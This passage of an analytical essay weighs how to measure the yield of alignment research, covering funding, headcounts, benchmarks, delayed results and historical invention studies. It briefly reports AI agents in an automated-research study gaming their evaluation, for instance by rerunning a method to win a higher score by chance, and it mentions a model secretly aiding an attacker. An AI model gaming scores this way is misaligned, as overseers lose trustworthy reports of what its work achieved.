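Trained researchers are also an output. According to a version of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did their work on autoencoders in a group led by Neel Nanda at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. After helping to test the autoencoder agenda as a trainee, Engels co-wrote DeepMind's post making the case for its replacement, pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists that post under an agenda with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time equivalents.

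A programme can inflate its count of trained people by including everyone who attended, even those who would have become alignment researchers anyway. An evaluator could also double count by recording the autoencoder paper, its negative finding, the change of direction that followed and Engels's training as four outputs, although much of their value comes from the same few months of work. If trained people count as outputs, the evaluator should either leave out their later papers or split the credit between the papers and the training.

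### When the value depends on how hard alignment is

Each output also needs a value, and since this depends on how hard alignment is, it helps to work out the probability at which one method overtakes another. Suppose method A is worth 10 if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. Method B is worth nothing in the easy case and, in expectation, 5 in the hard case. If *p* is the probability of the hard case, then A has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) and B has an expected value of 5*p*. B is ahead when

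$$5p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

For someone who gives the hard case a 60 per cent probability, A has an expected value of 4 and B has an expected value of 3. They should therefore prefer A, even though they think it will probably be worthless.

The 5 is itself an estimate. It could stand for a one-in-ten chance that B leads to something worth 50. The threshold moves a long way if that chance changes:

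| Chance that B succeeds if alignment is hard | B's expected value in the hard case | B is ahead if the hard case is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 91% |
| 10% | 5 | 67% |
| 20% | 10 | 50% |
| 40% | 20 | 33% |

Experiments on present models can determine much of A's value, but there may be no comparable evidence on whether B's chance of success is 2 or 20 per cent. Disagreements about theoretical work may therefore come from different estimates of that chance as much as from different views about how hard alignment is.

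A method that works moderately well whether alignment is easy or hard can be better than methods A and B, which each work in only one case. If method C is worth 4 in both cases, it beats A when the probability of the hard case is above 60 per cent and beats B when it is below 80 per cent. At two thirds, A and B are worth about 3.3 each, compared with 4 for C. Funders who are very unsure how hard alignment is therefore have a reason to look for methods like C before choosing between A and B.

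This also limits what the baseline and adoption tests can show. Constitutional Classifiers survived many hours of attacks by people, but Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety assigns safeguards of this kind to the average case. That testing provides little evidence of how the filter would perform if the model were secretly helping the attacker. In the hard case, a method's record on current models may not predict its value well.

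### A common scale, and the work it leaves out

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, can be misleading, even though they seem to let evaluators compare methods with less judgement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with the models' general capability. A company could build a more capable model and present its higher score as progress in safety. An evaluator using those scores would credit alignment researchers with improvements that came from making models bigger or training them better.

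Comparing the same model with and without a method avoids much of this problem. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made this comparison for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed:

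$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure and took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

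For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing methods, reading earlier papers and building on one another's results. A method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, but couldn't use the benchmarks' data or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

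For comparison, 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

This comparison between human and automated researchers favored the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas.

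The capability check was also fairly loose. Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working without degrading capabilities, but the full study reports that instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Those methods passed because the samples were so small that only a drop of about 11 to 13 points would reliably fail. A scale that ignores such losses will overrate methods that make a model safer but less useful.

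After this study, simply counting described methods looks even less sensible. The agents wrote up 1,601 methods, each in its own short paper, about twice as many as there are links in Arb Research's review of a whole year. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had just rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

A second experiment tested the approach on a model closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to design training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Developers may soon be able to find and rank methods cheaply in this way for failures they can already measure.

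Theorists could use the scale too, since an idea can start from a theory and the study's team implemented the human ideas. But every entry in the main comparison had to be a program that trains the model and returns its new weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Constitutional Classifiers wouldn't qualify because much of the system sits outside the model. Control procedures, tools for inspecting models and benchmarks wouldn't qualify either, although the agents would have had nothing to optimise if people hadn't built the benchmarks.

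Some problems have no suitable benchmark. Chen and colleagues exclude scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge because people can't reliably check the answers, so an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Their method also can't address failures that nobody has yet discovered, and it would be slow on those that appear only after days of autonomous work. Much of the theoretical research on alignment is about these problems. Giving that research a score of zero would treat it as having failed a test that couldn't be applied to it.

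## Adjusting for money, people and computing power

To calculate yield, an evaluator needs figures for each side's money, staff and computing power. Theorists have had much less of all three than experimenters, but nobody knows exactly how much less, because a lot of the work and spending on both sides goes unrecorded.

### People

One public headcount, from September 2025, covers 70 organisations in technical AI safety, a field that includes alignment but also areas such as security and protection against misuse. It puts about 620 FTEs at the organisations still active, roughly twice an estimate of 300 from 2022. Adding up its entries by type of work gives these totals:

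| Type of work | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Everything else | 37 | 6% |

Of the 12 theorists, four work at the Alignment Research Center and eight at three small agent-foundations groups. MIRI alone had 10 people in agent foundations until 2024. Its technical research ended that year, according to the same list.

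The headcount gives each organisation a single category, so it counts some theorists under other categories. It puts all 50 of the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff under evaluations, although Arb Research estimate that 5 to 10 FTEs work on asymptotic guarantees, an agenda that the institute funds. It puts the eight people at Timaeus under interpretability, but they work from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Moving both groups would raise theory from 12 people to between 25 and 30, or 4 to 5 per cent of the total. Arb Research's estimates for seven theoretical agendas, excluding agent foundations, add up to between 13 and 63. Theory is a small part of the field on any of these figures, but estimates of its output per person could vary by a factor of five depending on the figure used.

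The headcount also has errors. Its compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Apart Research, which runs research programmes for newcomers, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Deleting the smaller entry would lower the headcount by nearly the number of theorists, and deleting the larger would lower it by three times that number.

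A university researcher objected that the list counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that it misses most Chinese institutes and many academics who do relevant work without using the label. The compiler largely agreed. Another critic pointed out the opposite error in a companion list of governance groups, which counted 25 FTEs at his own institute although perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The first critic expected the missing people to outnumber those wrongly included. Many of the missing people are probably in machine-learning departments, where most work is experimental, so a complete count might make theory's share even smaller.

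A headcount for one year also can't be used directly to judge several years of output, because staff numbers change. The compiler estimates that they grew by about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, the five years to 2025 contain about 2,200 person-years, whereas multiplying the latest headcount of 620 by five gives 3,100. Using the latest headcount for the whole period therefore understates the yield of any agenda that has grown quickly, and most of those are experimental.

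### Money

Theorists used to work on small grants. In the 2023 edition of the shallow review, Gavin and others recorded $33,200 for one researcher's work on predictions that influence what they predict, and $60,300 for two people seeking a formal definition of disempowerment. A team of about three, trying to write an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics, had at least $438,000. The same review lists $5.3 million a year for the whole of Redwood Research, the non-profit best known for AI control. For OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was preparing to align an automated researcher, they estimated about $100 million for computing power alone, or more than $3 million for each of its roughly 30 staff.

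One large exception was the Open Agency Architecture, a plan to have AI build a detailed model of the world and then to verify formally that an AI system's plans respect human preferences. The review lists it under theory and puts its funding at very roughly £50 million, with the British state among its backers.

Established theory groups got more money than individuals, but still not much. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* (2026) lists a 2025 grant of $1.65 million to the university for AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how difficult problems are for computers to solve.

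In July 2026 the same funder committed $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that combines theory with experiments. That is 128 times the grant to the Alignment Research Center. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. So large philanthropic grants no longer go only to experimenters. An evaluation of theory's output up to 2025 should still use the old budgets, because the new money can't have paid for earlier results.

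Public grant programmes are harder to divide between theory and experiment. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which also has money from companies and charities, has awarded over £27 million to some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. Its fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In one project, economists study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control. In another, physicists at Stanford have a new method for training neural networks whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and they will test it on real models. Classifying the second project as either theory or experiment would be arbitrary.

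Other programmes clearly fund experiments. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Alignment Project grants are similar in size, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million. So outside the companies, a single experimental project may cost no more than a theoretical one.

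### Costs that budgets don't show

The biggest gap in the figures is spending inside companies, since AI developers don't publish their alignment budgets. Arb Research could only estimate that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large developers. Arb gives Google DeepMind's total spending for 2024 as £1.3 billion, but this leaves out most of the real cost, including the computing power for its Gemini models. If safety researchers accounted for 3 per cent of the published figure, their share would be £39 million, which is more than the first round of the Alignment Project even without the missing computing power.

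Many company staff also work on both safety and the product. Post-training teams take a model that can already predict text and teach it to be a helpful, well-behaved assistant, so the same training runs serve customers and alignment. Arb Research estimate that this work involves more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", and the guess in the 2023 edition was about 1,000. The headcount of 620 includes 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, so it must leave out most of these staff.

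There is no single correct way to divide a joint cost. Suppose a post-training team of 100 people would need only 80 if it ignored safety, and its safety methods are worth 10 units of output a year. Counting the whole team towards alignment gives 0.1 units per person, while counting only the 20 extra people gives 0.5. The second figure is better for a company deciding whether to keep the 20. It would mislead a charity wanting to reproduce the work from scratch, because the charity would also have to pay for the other 80.

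Computing power is a large expense for many experiments, but theorists have traditionally spent almost nothing on it. Experimenters often get it in kind, so the grant amount may not include it. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for training models on the company's service, and the Alignment Project can supply computing credits as well as cash. An evaluator who counts only the cash will underestimate the cost of these experiments. Researchers inside companies may also have early access to unreleased models, which outsiders can't always buy.

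Theory is becoming more expensive too. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution needs tokens for AI systems that help with the reasoning and processors for small and medium experiments, but plans no large training runs. In its founding post, Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, and is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million if this works. Treating theorists' computing costs as zero is reasonable for most work up to 2025, but not for work done this way.

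Most records leave out unpaid and part-time work. The 2023 review names three people working on "boundaries", an attempt to formalise the separation between an agent and its surroundings, but estimates only one FTE because only one of them was full-time. It lists Timaeus with 10 FTEs and $145,000, or $14,500 per FTE. Nobody could employ ten full-time researchers for that, so the group must have had other funding or staff who worked for very little. Dividing its output by the recorded funding would make it look extraordinarily productive.

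Experimenters have volunteers as well. Gavin lists about 12 FTEs and roughly 50 part-time volunteers for interpretability work at EleutherAI. If each volunteer gave four hours a week, they would add about 5 FTEs, or 40 per cent of the listed FTEs. Two professors who each spend half their time on a theoretical agenda with three paid staff would add a third. Small agendas, which include most theoretical ones, are therefore the most likely to have a misleading yield.

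### Average and marginal yield

For the next grant, the past average matters less than marginal yield, the extra value from the next unit of resources.

Suppose agenda A has 100 people and produces 50 outputs a year, all of equal value. Agenda B has 4 people and produces 4. The average yield is 0.5 outputs per person for A and 1 for B, so B looks twice as good. To find what another person would add, the evaluator also needs to know how output responds to staff:

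$$\text{marginal yield} = \text{average yield} \times \frac{\text{percentage rise in output}}{\text{percentage rise in staff}}$$

Economists call this fraction an elasticity. If it is 1, doubling the staff doubles the output. It is usually lower when the best people and problems come first. Suppose it is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, perhaps because B's results depend on ideas that only its founders have. One more person then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 outputs to A and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to B. The funder should therefore choose A, although its average yield is half of B's.

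The formula is exact only for small changes, and one extra person would increase A's staff by 1 per cent but B's by 25 per cent. If B's elasticity stays at 0.2 as its staff grows, the fifth person adds about 0.18 outputs instead of 0.2, which makes A's lead slightly larger. But if B's elasticity were 0.3, the fifth person would add roughly 0.28 and B would be ahead. The choice therefore depends on whether B's elasticity is 0.2 or 0.3, and nobody has measured elasticities that precisely for any alignment agenda.

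Computing costs can reverse the ranking again. Suppose each researcher costs $200,000 a year, and each person on agenda A also needs $300,000 of computing. A produces 0.25 outputs for $500,000, or half an output per million dollars. B produces 0.2 outputs for $200,000, or one output per million. A funder short of money should choose B, while a company with money to spare and only one able recruit should choose A. An evaluator therefore has to say which resource is scarce before ranking the agendas.

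Some donors already try to estimate marginal value directly. Lightcone Commons is a new platform for coordinating grants, with a first round of about $20 million. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi writes that each participant draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much they value giving the applicant more money as its funding grows. Participants then take turns giving to whichever applicant is highest on their own curves. The curves are guesses, but they estimate the right quantity. The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, warns that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use, and that applicants have a reason to pitch themselves aggressively.

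Whole agendas can become crowded too. In 2023 Gavin suggested, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability probably already had enough people. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders fit that view but don't prove it, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to how many people work on it.

### Whether theory was starved

There are two common explanations for why theory teams have stayed so small. One is that funders gave them too little money, in which case more funding would have produced more results. The other is that very few people could do the work, so extra money would mostly have gone unspent or paid for weaker research.

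Resolution makes a version of the first argument. It acknowledges that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet affected how developers build their most advanced systems. It blames this partly on scale, since small organisations struggle to pay for the engineering needed to try theoretical ideas on large models or to automate research. When it launched, it knew of no large alignment organisation focused on theory. If this is right, small budgets partly explain theory's thin record. The grants of 2022 and 2023 support the argument, as does the demand for money when the Alignment Project opened, with more than 800 applications for about 60 grants.

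Evidence for the second argument comes from the same organisation, Resolution. It says that a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse. It also says that the judgement to choose the right theorem or definition currently comes from long experience and intensive mentoring, but it doesn't plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. A grant can pay for people who already have this judgement, but it can't produce many more of them within a year or two.

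Both explanations can be partly true, because the number of able theorists in the field depends on what they have been offered. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Others with his training may have stayed in universities because alignment work meant short grants and low pay. Resolution now pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do. If mathematicians move into the field as a result, lack of money partly caused the earlier shortage of people, but if the same few dozen researchers just change employers, money wasn't the main limit.

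Hiring so far doesn't settle the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months and had merged with Timaeus. That is quick progress towards its target of 40 to 80 FTEs in two years, but other founders came from the UK institute's alignment team, so many of the 30 were already doing this work. If 20 of them were, the field has gained only 10 researchers, and the grant should get credit for the other 20 only to the extent that they now achieve more than before. Resolution was also looking for a chief operating officer, but an unfilled management post is weak evidence of a shortage of theorists. Research posts that stayed empty for a year despite good pay would be much better evidence.

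The conditions on the grant may provide some of this evidence. Of the $160 million, Resolution gets $52 million only if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. If it doesn't get that money because it couldn't find enough good researchers, the second explanation becomes more likely. Receiving the money would show that people were available at the salaries on offer, but not that they had produced anything useful.

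Rejected applications could show sooner whether money was the limit. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At the average grant size, funding all 101 would have cost about £45 million. Money was the limit if its reviewers thought the other 41 were nearly as good as the last few they funded, but not if quality fell sharply after the sixtieth. We can't tell from the total of 800 applications, because it includes weak proposals and experimental ones. The supply of grants is also unsteady. In February 2026 the institute promised to open another round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme unlikely in 2026.

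The most direct test is whether a theory group produces more after a large grant than it would have without one. Resolution's results could be compared fairly with those of small theory groups that use the same AI systems but have had no such grant. Comparing them only with the earlier record of Resolution's staff would be less fair, because AI systems have recently become much better at mathematics and would have helped the staff anyway. If Resolution's output per person rises well above that of the small groups, a lack of money and scale was probably holding theorists back. If the small groups improve just as much, the gains came mainly from the new AI systems.

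## Allowing for results that arrive late

Even with accurate figures for money and staff, an evaluator can count only the results that have appeared so far. Statisticians use the word censoring for the loss of information when observation ends before a result has had time to appear. At the end of a five-year medical trial, for example, researchers know that a surviving patient lived at least five years, but not how much longer the patient will live. Someone comparing research agendas in 2026 has the same problem with work from 2024, which may lead to nothing or may lead to something in 2035. (This is also one reason why recent papers have few citations.)

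Censoring matters more because some agendas take longer than others to produce usable results. An experimenter who finds a gap in a model's safety training can help fix it in the next training run, whereas a new definition of agency may need years of further theorems, then experiments and engineering, before a developer can use it.

The delay also depends on what the evaluator counts as an output. Theorists can often publish a theorem within a year or two of starting on it, so censoring has little effect on a count of theorems but a large effect on a count of techniques that developers have adopted.

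### How a cut-off date hides results

Suppose researchers spread their effort evenly over *T* years, and each piece of work produces its result after a random delay with an average of *m* years. The simplest assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that a result that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving next year, however long people have already waited for it. Work done *s* years before the cut-off then has a probability of 1 − e^(−*s*/*m*) of having produced its result. Averaging this over all the years of work gives the share of eventual results that an evaluator can see at year *T*:

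$$\text{share visible} = 1 - \frac{m}{T}\left(1 - e^{-T/m}\right)$$

After ten years, an agenda with an average delay of 2 years would show about 80 per cent of its eventual results, and one with an average delay of 15 years would show 27 per cent. If the two agendas were equally productive in the long run, the first would look three times as productive. The gap closes slowly:

| Years of work | Visible, average delay 2 years | Visible, average delay 15 years | Apparent advantage |
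|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 15% | 4.2 times |
| 10 | 80% | 27% | 3.0 times |
| 20 | 90% | 45% | 2.0 times |
| 40 | 95% | 65% | 1.5 times |

An evaluator who knew the delays could correct for them by dividing each agenda's visible output by its visible share. In the earlier invented example, over ten years theorists produced 3 units of visible output from 30 person-years and experimenters produced 200 from 1,000, so the yields were 0.1 and 0.2 units per person-year. With average delays of 15 years for theory and 2 for experiment, the corrected totals are about 11 and 250 units. The yields become 0.37 for theory and 0.25 for experiment, which reverses the ranking.

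However, this reversal holds only if we assume the theorists' average delay is at least about nine years. The correction also amplifies the effect of luck, because each unit of theoretical output that happened to appear before the cut-off adds 3.7 units to the corrected total. One lucky result can therefore change which group is ahead.

Experimental agendas are censored too, especially those that have grown quickly, because much of their work is recent. An agenda of constant size with an average delay of 2 years would have 80 per cent of its results visible after ten years. If it grew by 21 per cent a year, the rate estimated for the whole field's staff, about 68 per cent would be visible. Its apparent advantage over a theoretical agenda of constant size with an average delay of 15 years would then be 2.5 times instead of three.

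### Two studies of where inventions came from

In the 1960s two American agencies traced finished inventions back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions about basic science. They also looked back over very different lengths of time, so comparing them is a rough test of how much the length affects the conclusion.

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report of a study that the US Defense Department formally set up in 1965. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind hadn't used, then traced each advance back to the people who had produced it. They counted each new idea, together with the work to examine or test it, as one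 "event". They documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

The teams looked only at work done after the Second World War, a period of about 20 years. Of the events, 61 per cent were aimed at a specific military system. More than 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. A draft of the 1966 interim report concluded that recent undirected research, or basic research done to expand knowledge in general, had contributed very little. After federal science agencies expressed concern, the final wording was that recent science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

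The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas. Its researchers traced events as far back as the 1850s and sorted them into non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge; mission-oriented research, done with a particular application in mind; and development.

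Ferrites, magnetic compounds first used commercially in computer memories in the early 1950s, show why this mattered. The researchers traced them back to work on crystal chemistry in 1895. A study with a 20-year limit would have started in the 1930s and missed the first 35 years or so. About 70 per cent of the events across the five innovations were non-mission research, and the National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations had originated in such research.

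In *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, a later review of how governments assess research, Kostoff (1995) argued that Hindsight's time limit hid the contribution of basic science. He wrote that mission-oriented events are most common about ten years before an innovation, and non-mission events about thirty years before. In some cases an evaluator might have to go back eight or nine decades to find the first critical event.

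The TRACES figures allow a rough check of that explanation. 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones, so a 20-year limit would have kept only 30 per cent of the non-mission events and 62 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and 21 of those would remain. Even if all of the other 30 remained too, non-mission research would make up 41 per cent of the total. The limit would have removed much of its lead, but its contribution would still not have been small.

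So something besides the time limit must explain the rest of the disagreement. The Hindsight events become less frequent well before the 20-year limit, which would be surprising if many contributions lay just beyond it. The Defense Department studied improvements to existing types of equipment, which engineers can often make with established science, while most of the innovations in TRACES were new kinds of technology. The two groups also classified research differently, and counting events gives every event equal credit, whatever its importance.

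Each sponsor also got a result that suited it. The Defense Department reported that 95 per cent of the knowledge it used came from work it had supported directly or indirectly, and said it would therefore keep asking for research money. The National Science Foundation, which sponsored the other study, funds basic science. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, sides with the military and accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the other result in advance. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned against using its findings to judge basic science. It pointed out that someone who didn't know wave mechanics was unlikely to have invented the transistor, and that engineers rely on old science they learned as students.

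### How long the delays were

The TRACES events also give a measured distribution of delays from research to innovation:

| Time from research to innovation | Non-mission research | Mission-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 15% | 38% |
| 10 to 20 years | 15% | 24% |
| 20 to 30 years | 40% | 16% |
| Over 30 years | 30% | 22% |

The non-mission delays cluster between 20 and 30 years, whereas an exponential curve would peak at the start. If the short delays were spread evenly over the first decade, ten years of steady non-mission research would have shown only 7 or 8 per cent of its eventual results by the end of that time, compared with 19 per cent for mission-oriented research. These figures understate early progress because they measure the time to a finished innovation, and many useful intermediate results came sooner.

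Most alignment theorists have a particular application in mind, unlike the pure mathematicians some of them cite to defend slow progress, whose work found a use generations later. In the Defense Department's terms, most alignment theory is closer to directed basic research, which scientists do to solve an assigned problem. The Hindsight teams found that directed research reached systems development about nine years after its conception, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more.

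The nine-year figure may be too low because of the same time limit. Suppose delays were exponentially distributed and a steady flow of research fed into the equipment. If the true average delay were 15 years, a study covering only the last 20 years would give an average of about eight. If the true average were 30 years, it would still give only about nine, because the study would miss the delays longer than 20 years that distinguish the two cases.

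Both studies also began with successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often research of either kind fails to lead to an advance. Kostoff notes that sponsors have little interest in tracing research that may have led to nothing, and that tracking research forward is harder than tracing it back. A later study by the National Cancer Institute added comparison sets of papers, which help show whether the papers behind an advance were unusual. A forward study of alignment research would list every theoretical proposal from a given year and follow all of them, including the forgotten ones.

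### When waiting becomes an excuse

Supporters of a research agenda can always excuse a lack of results by saying that results will come later. If the agenda has produced nothing after ten years, they can say it needs twenty, and after twenty they can say it needs forty. Nobody can refute this by waiting, but a long period without results should still lower an evaluator's confidence in the agenda. How much depends on how long supporters say the results will take.

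Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50 per cent probability that an agenda is productive. A productive agenda gets its first result after an exponential delay with average *m*, and an unproductive one never gets any. The probability that a productive agenda is still silent after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*), so by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{productive} \mid \text{no result by year } t) = \frac{e^{-t/m}}{e^{-t/m} + 1}$$

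If results take an average of 15 years to arrive, a productive agenda has a 51 per cent chance of having produced none after ten years. Ten years without results should therefore lower the evaluator's confidence that the agenda is productive from 50 to about 34 per cent. If the average delay is 2 years, that confidence should fall below 1 per cent. A decade without results is thus almost conclusive evidence against an agenda whose proponents promised quick results, but only moderate evidence against one whose proponents made no such promise.

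Supporters can protect an agenda's reputation by claiming a longer delay. But once the claimed delay is more than about 12 years, lengthening it further makes a first result in the next ten years less likely:

| Average delay claimed | Probability that the agenda is productive, after ten silent years | Probability of a first result in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | under 1% | under 1% |
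| 5 years | 12% | 10% |
| 15 years | 34% | 17% |
| 50 years | 45% | 8% |

Someone who assumes an average delay of 50 years can keep most of their original confidence, but they should expect only an 8 per cent chance of a first result in the next decade. That is about half the chance expected by someone who assumes an average delay of 15 years. For a funder who needs results within ten years, the longer delay is a weaker argument for a grant, even though it is a better defence of the lack of results so far.

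The calculation treats the agenda as a single line of work. If a productive agenda would have three independent lines, each with an average delay of 15 years, the chance that none has produced a result after ten years is only about 14 per cent. The evaluator's confidence should then fall to 12 per cent instead of 34. A lack of results is therefore stronger evidence against a large agenda with many separate projects than against a small one, and most theoretical agendas are small.

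The historical delays justify a smaller drop in confidence. If a productive theoretical agenda took as long as the mission-oriented research in TRACES, it would have a 62 per cent chance of showing nothing after ten years, and confidence that the agenda is productive should fall only to 38 per cent. With the delays of non-mission research, it should fall to 46 per cent. However, this evidence comes from finished innovations, so it suits an evaluator who counts only techniques in use. The calculation doesn't apply in this form if the evaluator also counts negative results or concepts that changed an experiment, because alignment theorists have already produced some of these.

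### Milestones stated in advance

An evaluator can learn about a slow agenda sooner if its researchers say in advance what they expect to achieve along the way. Suppose a productive agenda has a 70 per cent chance of reaching some milestone within three years, and an unproductive one has a 20 per cent chance. An evaluator who is initially 50 per cent confident that the agenda is productive should become 78 per cent confident if the researchers reach the milestone and 27 per cent confident if they miss it. Three years without a final result would lower that confidence only to 45 per cent, if productive agendas take an average of 15 years to produce one.

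The milestone has to be something that an unproductive agenda would probably miss. Five papers or a workshop would be a poor choice, because a group with no good ideas could manage that too. If an unproductive agenda had a 65 per cent chance of reaching the milestone, reaching it would raise confidence only to 52 per cent.

Good milestones are harder to write for theory than for experiments, but it is possible. For heuristic explanations, researchers could promise to estimate how often a small network gives some rare output more accurately than random testing does with the same computing power. In agent foundations, they could agree on a list of simple systems and promise a definition that separates the agents from the rest without special exceptions. An outsider could check either result. The conditions on Resolution's grant, by contrast, test whether Resolution can grow but provide little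 evidence of whether its mathematics is progressing.

Researchers may stick to a milestone after discovering a better problem. They can avoid this by publicly revising the milestone before its deadline and explaining why. If they only revise milestones they were about to miss, they may be doing so to avoid recording a miss.

Even engineers with clear goals can be badly wrong about how close they are. The Defense Department started work on at least three of the systems in Project Hindsight (an air-to-surface missile, a transport aircraft and the Lance missile) after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The dates of the events showed otherwise, and for Lance about 41 per cent of them came after development had begun. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, designers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience. Theorists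 have less experience of finished products to extrapolate from and will probably miss many milestones too, so a single missed date shouldn't end an agenda. If the forecast was written down, a funder can at least see how large the error was.

An alternative to setting milestones is to ask experts whether the work will prove useful. Kostoff knew of no study that had compared reviewers' scores for research proposals with the research's later effects on technology, and thought confidence in such predictions rested more on faith than on evidence. Choosing a milestone also takes expert judgement, but the milestone sets a date on which that judgement can turn out to be wrong.

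### Results that come after the deadline

Alignment research may have a deadline, unlike work on the electron microscope, whose benefits count however late they arrive. A method for controlling very capable AI may be worthless if developers have already built such a system and lost control of it. Forecasts of when AI will be that capable range from a few years to several decades.

This works against the correction for censoring. An evaluator should credit a slow agenda with its pending results, but if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, only those that will arrive in time should count. If delays are exponential with mean *m* years, a pending result arrives within *D* years with probability 1 − e^(−*D*/*m*).

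In the invented example, the theorists had 3 visible units and about 8 still to come, while the experimenters had 200 and about 50 to come. Here is what happens to the yields if results after the deadline count for nothing:

| Years until the deadline | Pending theory that arrives in time | Pending experiments that arrive in time | Yield of theory | Yield of experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
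| 10 | 49% | 99% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 81% | almost all | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Theory ranks above empirical work only if the deadline is more than about 12 years away. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every output, cost and delay and still rank the two differently because one expects dangerous AI in 2031 and the other in 2051.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research, because it thought the field was very unlikely to make enough progress before AI smarter than humans caused a catastrophe. It doubted that technical work would produce results soon enough unless governments gave researchers more time. This judgement was about alignment research in general, so it isn't evidence that MIRI thought experimenters had the better approach.

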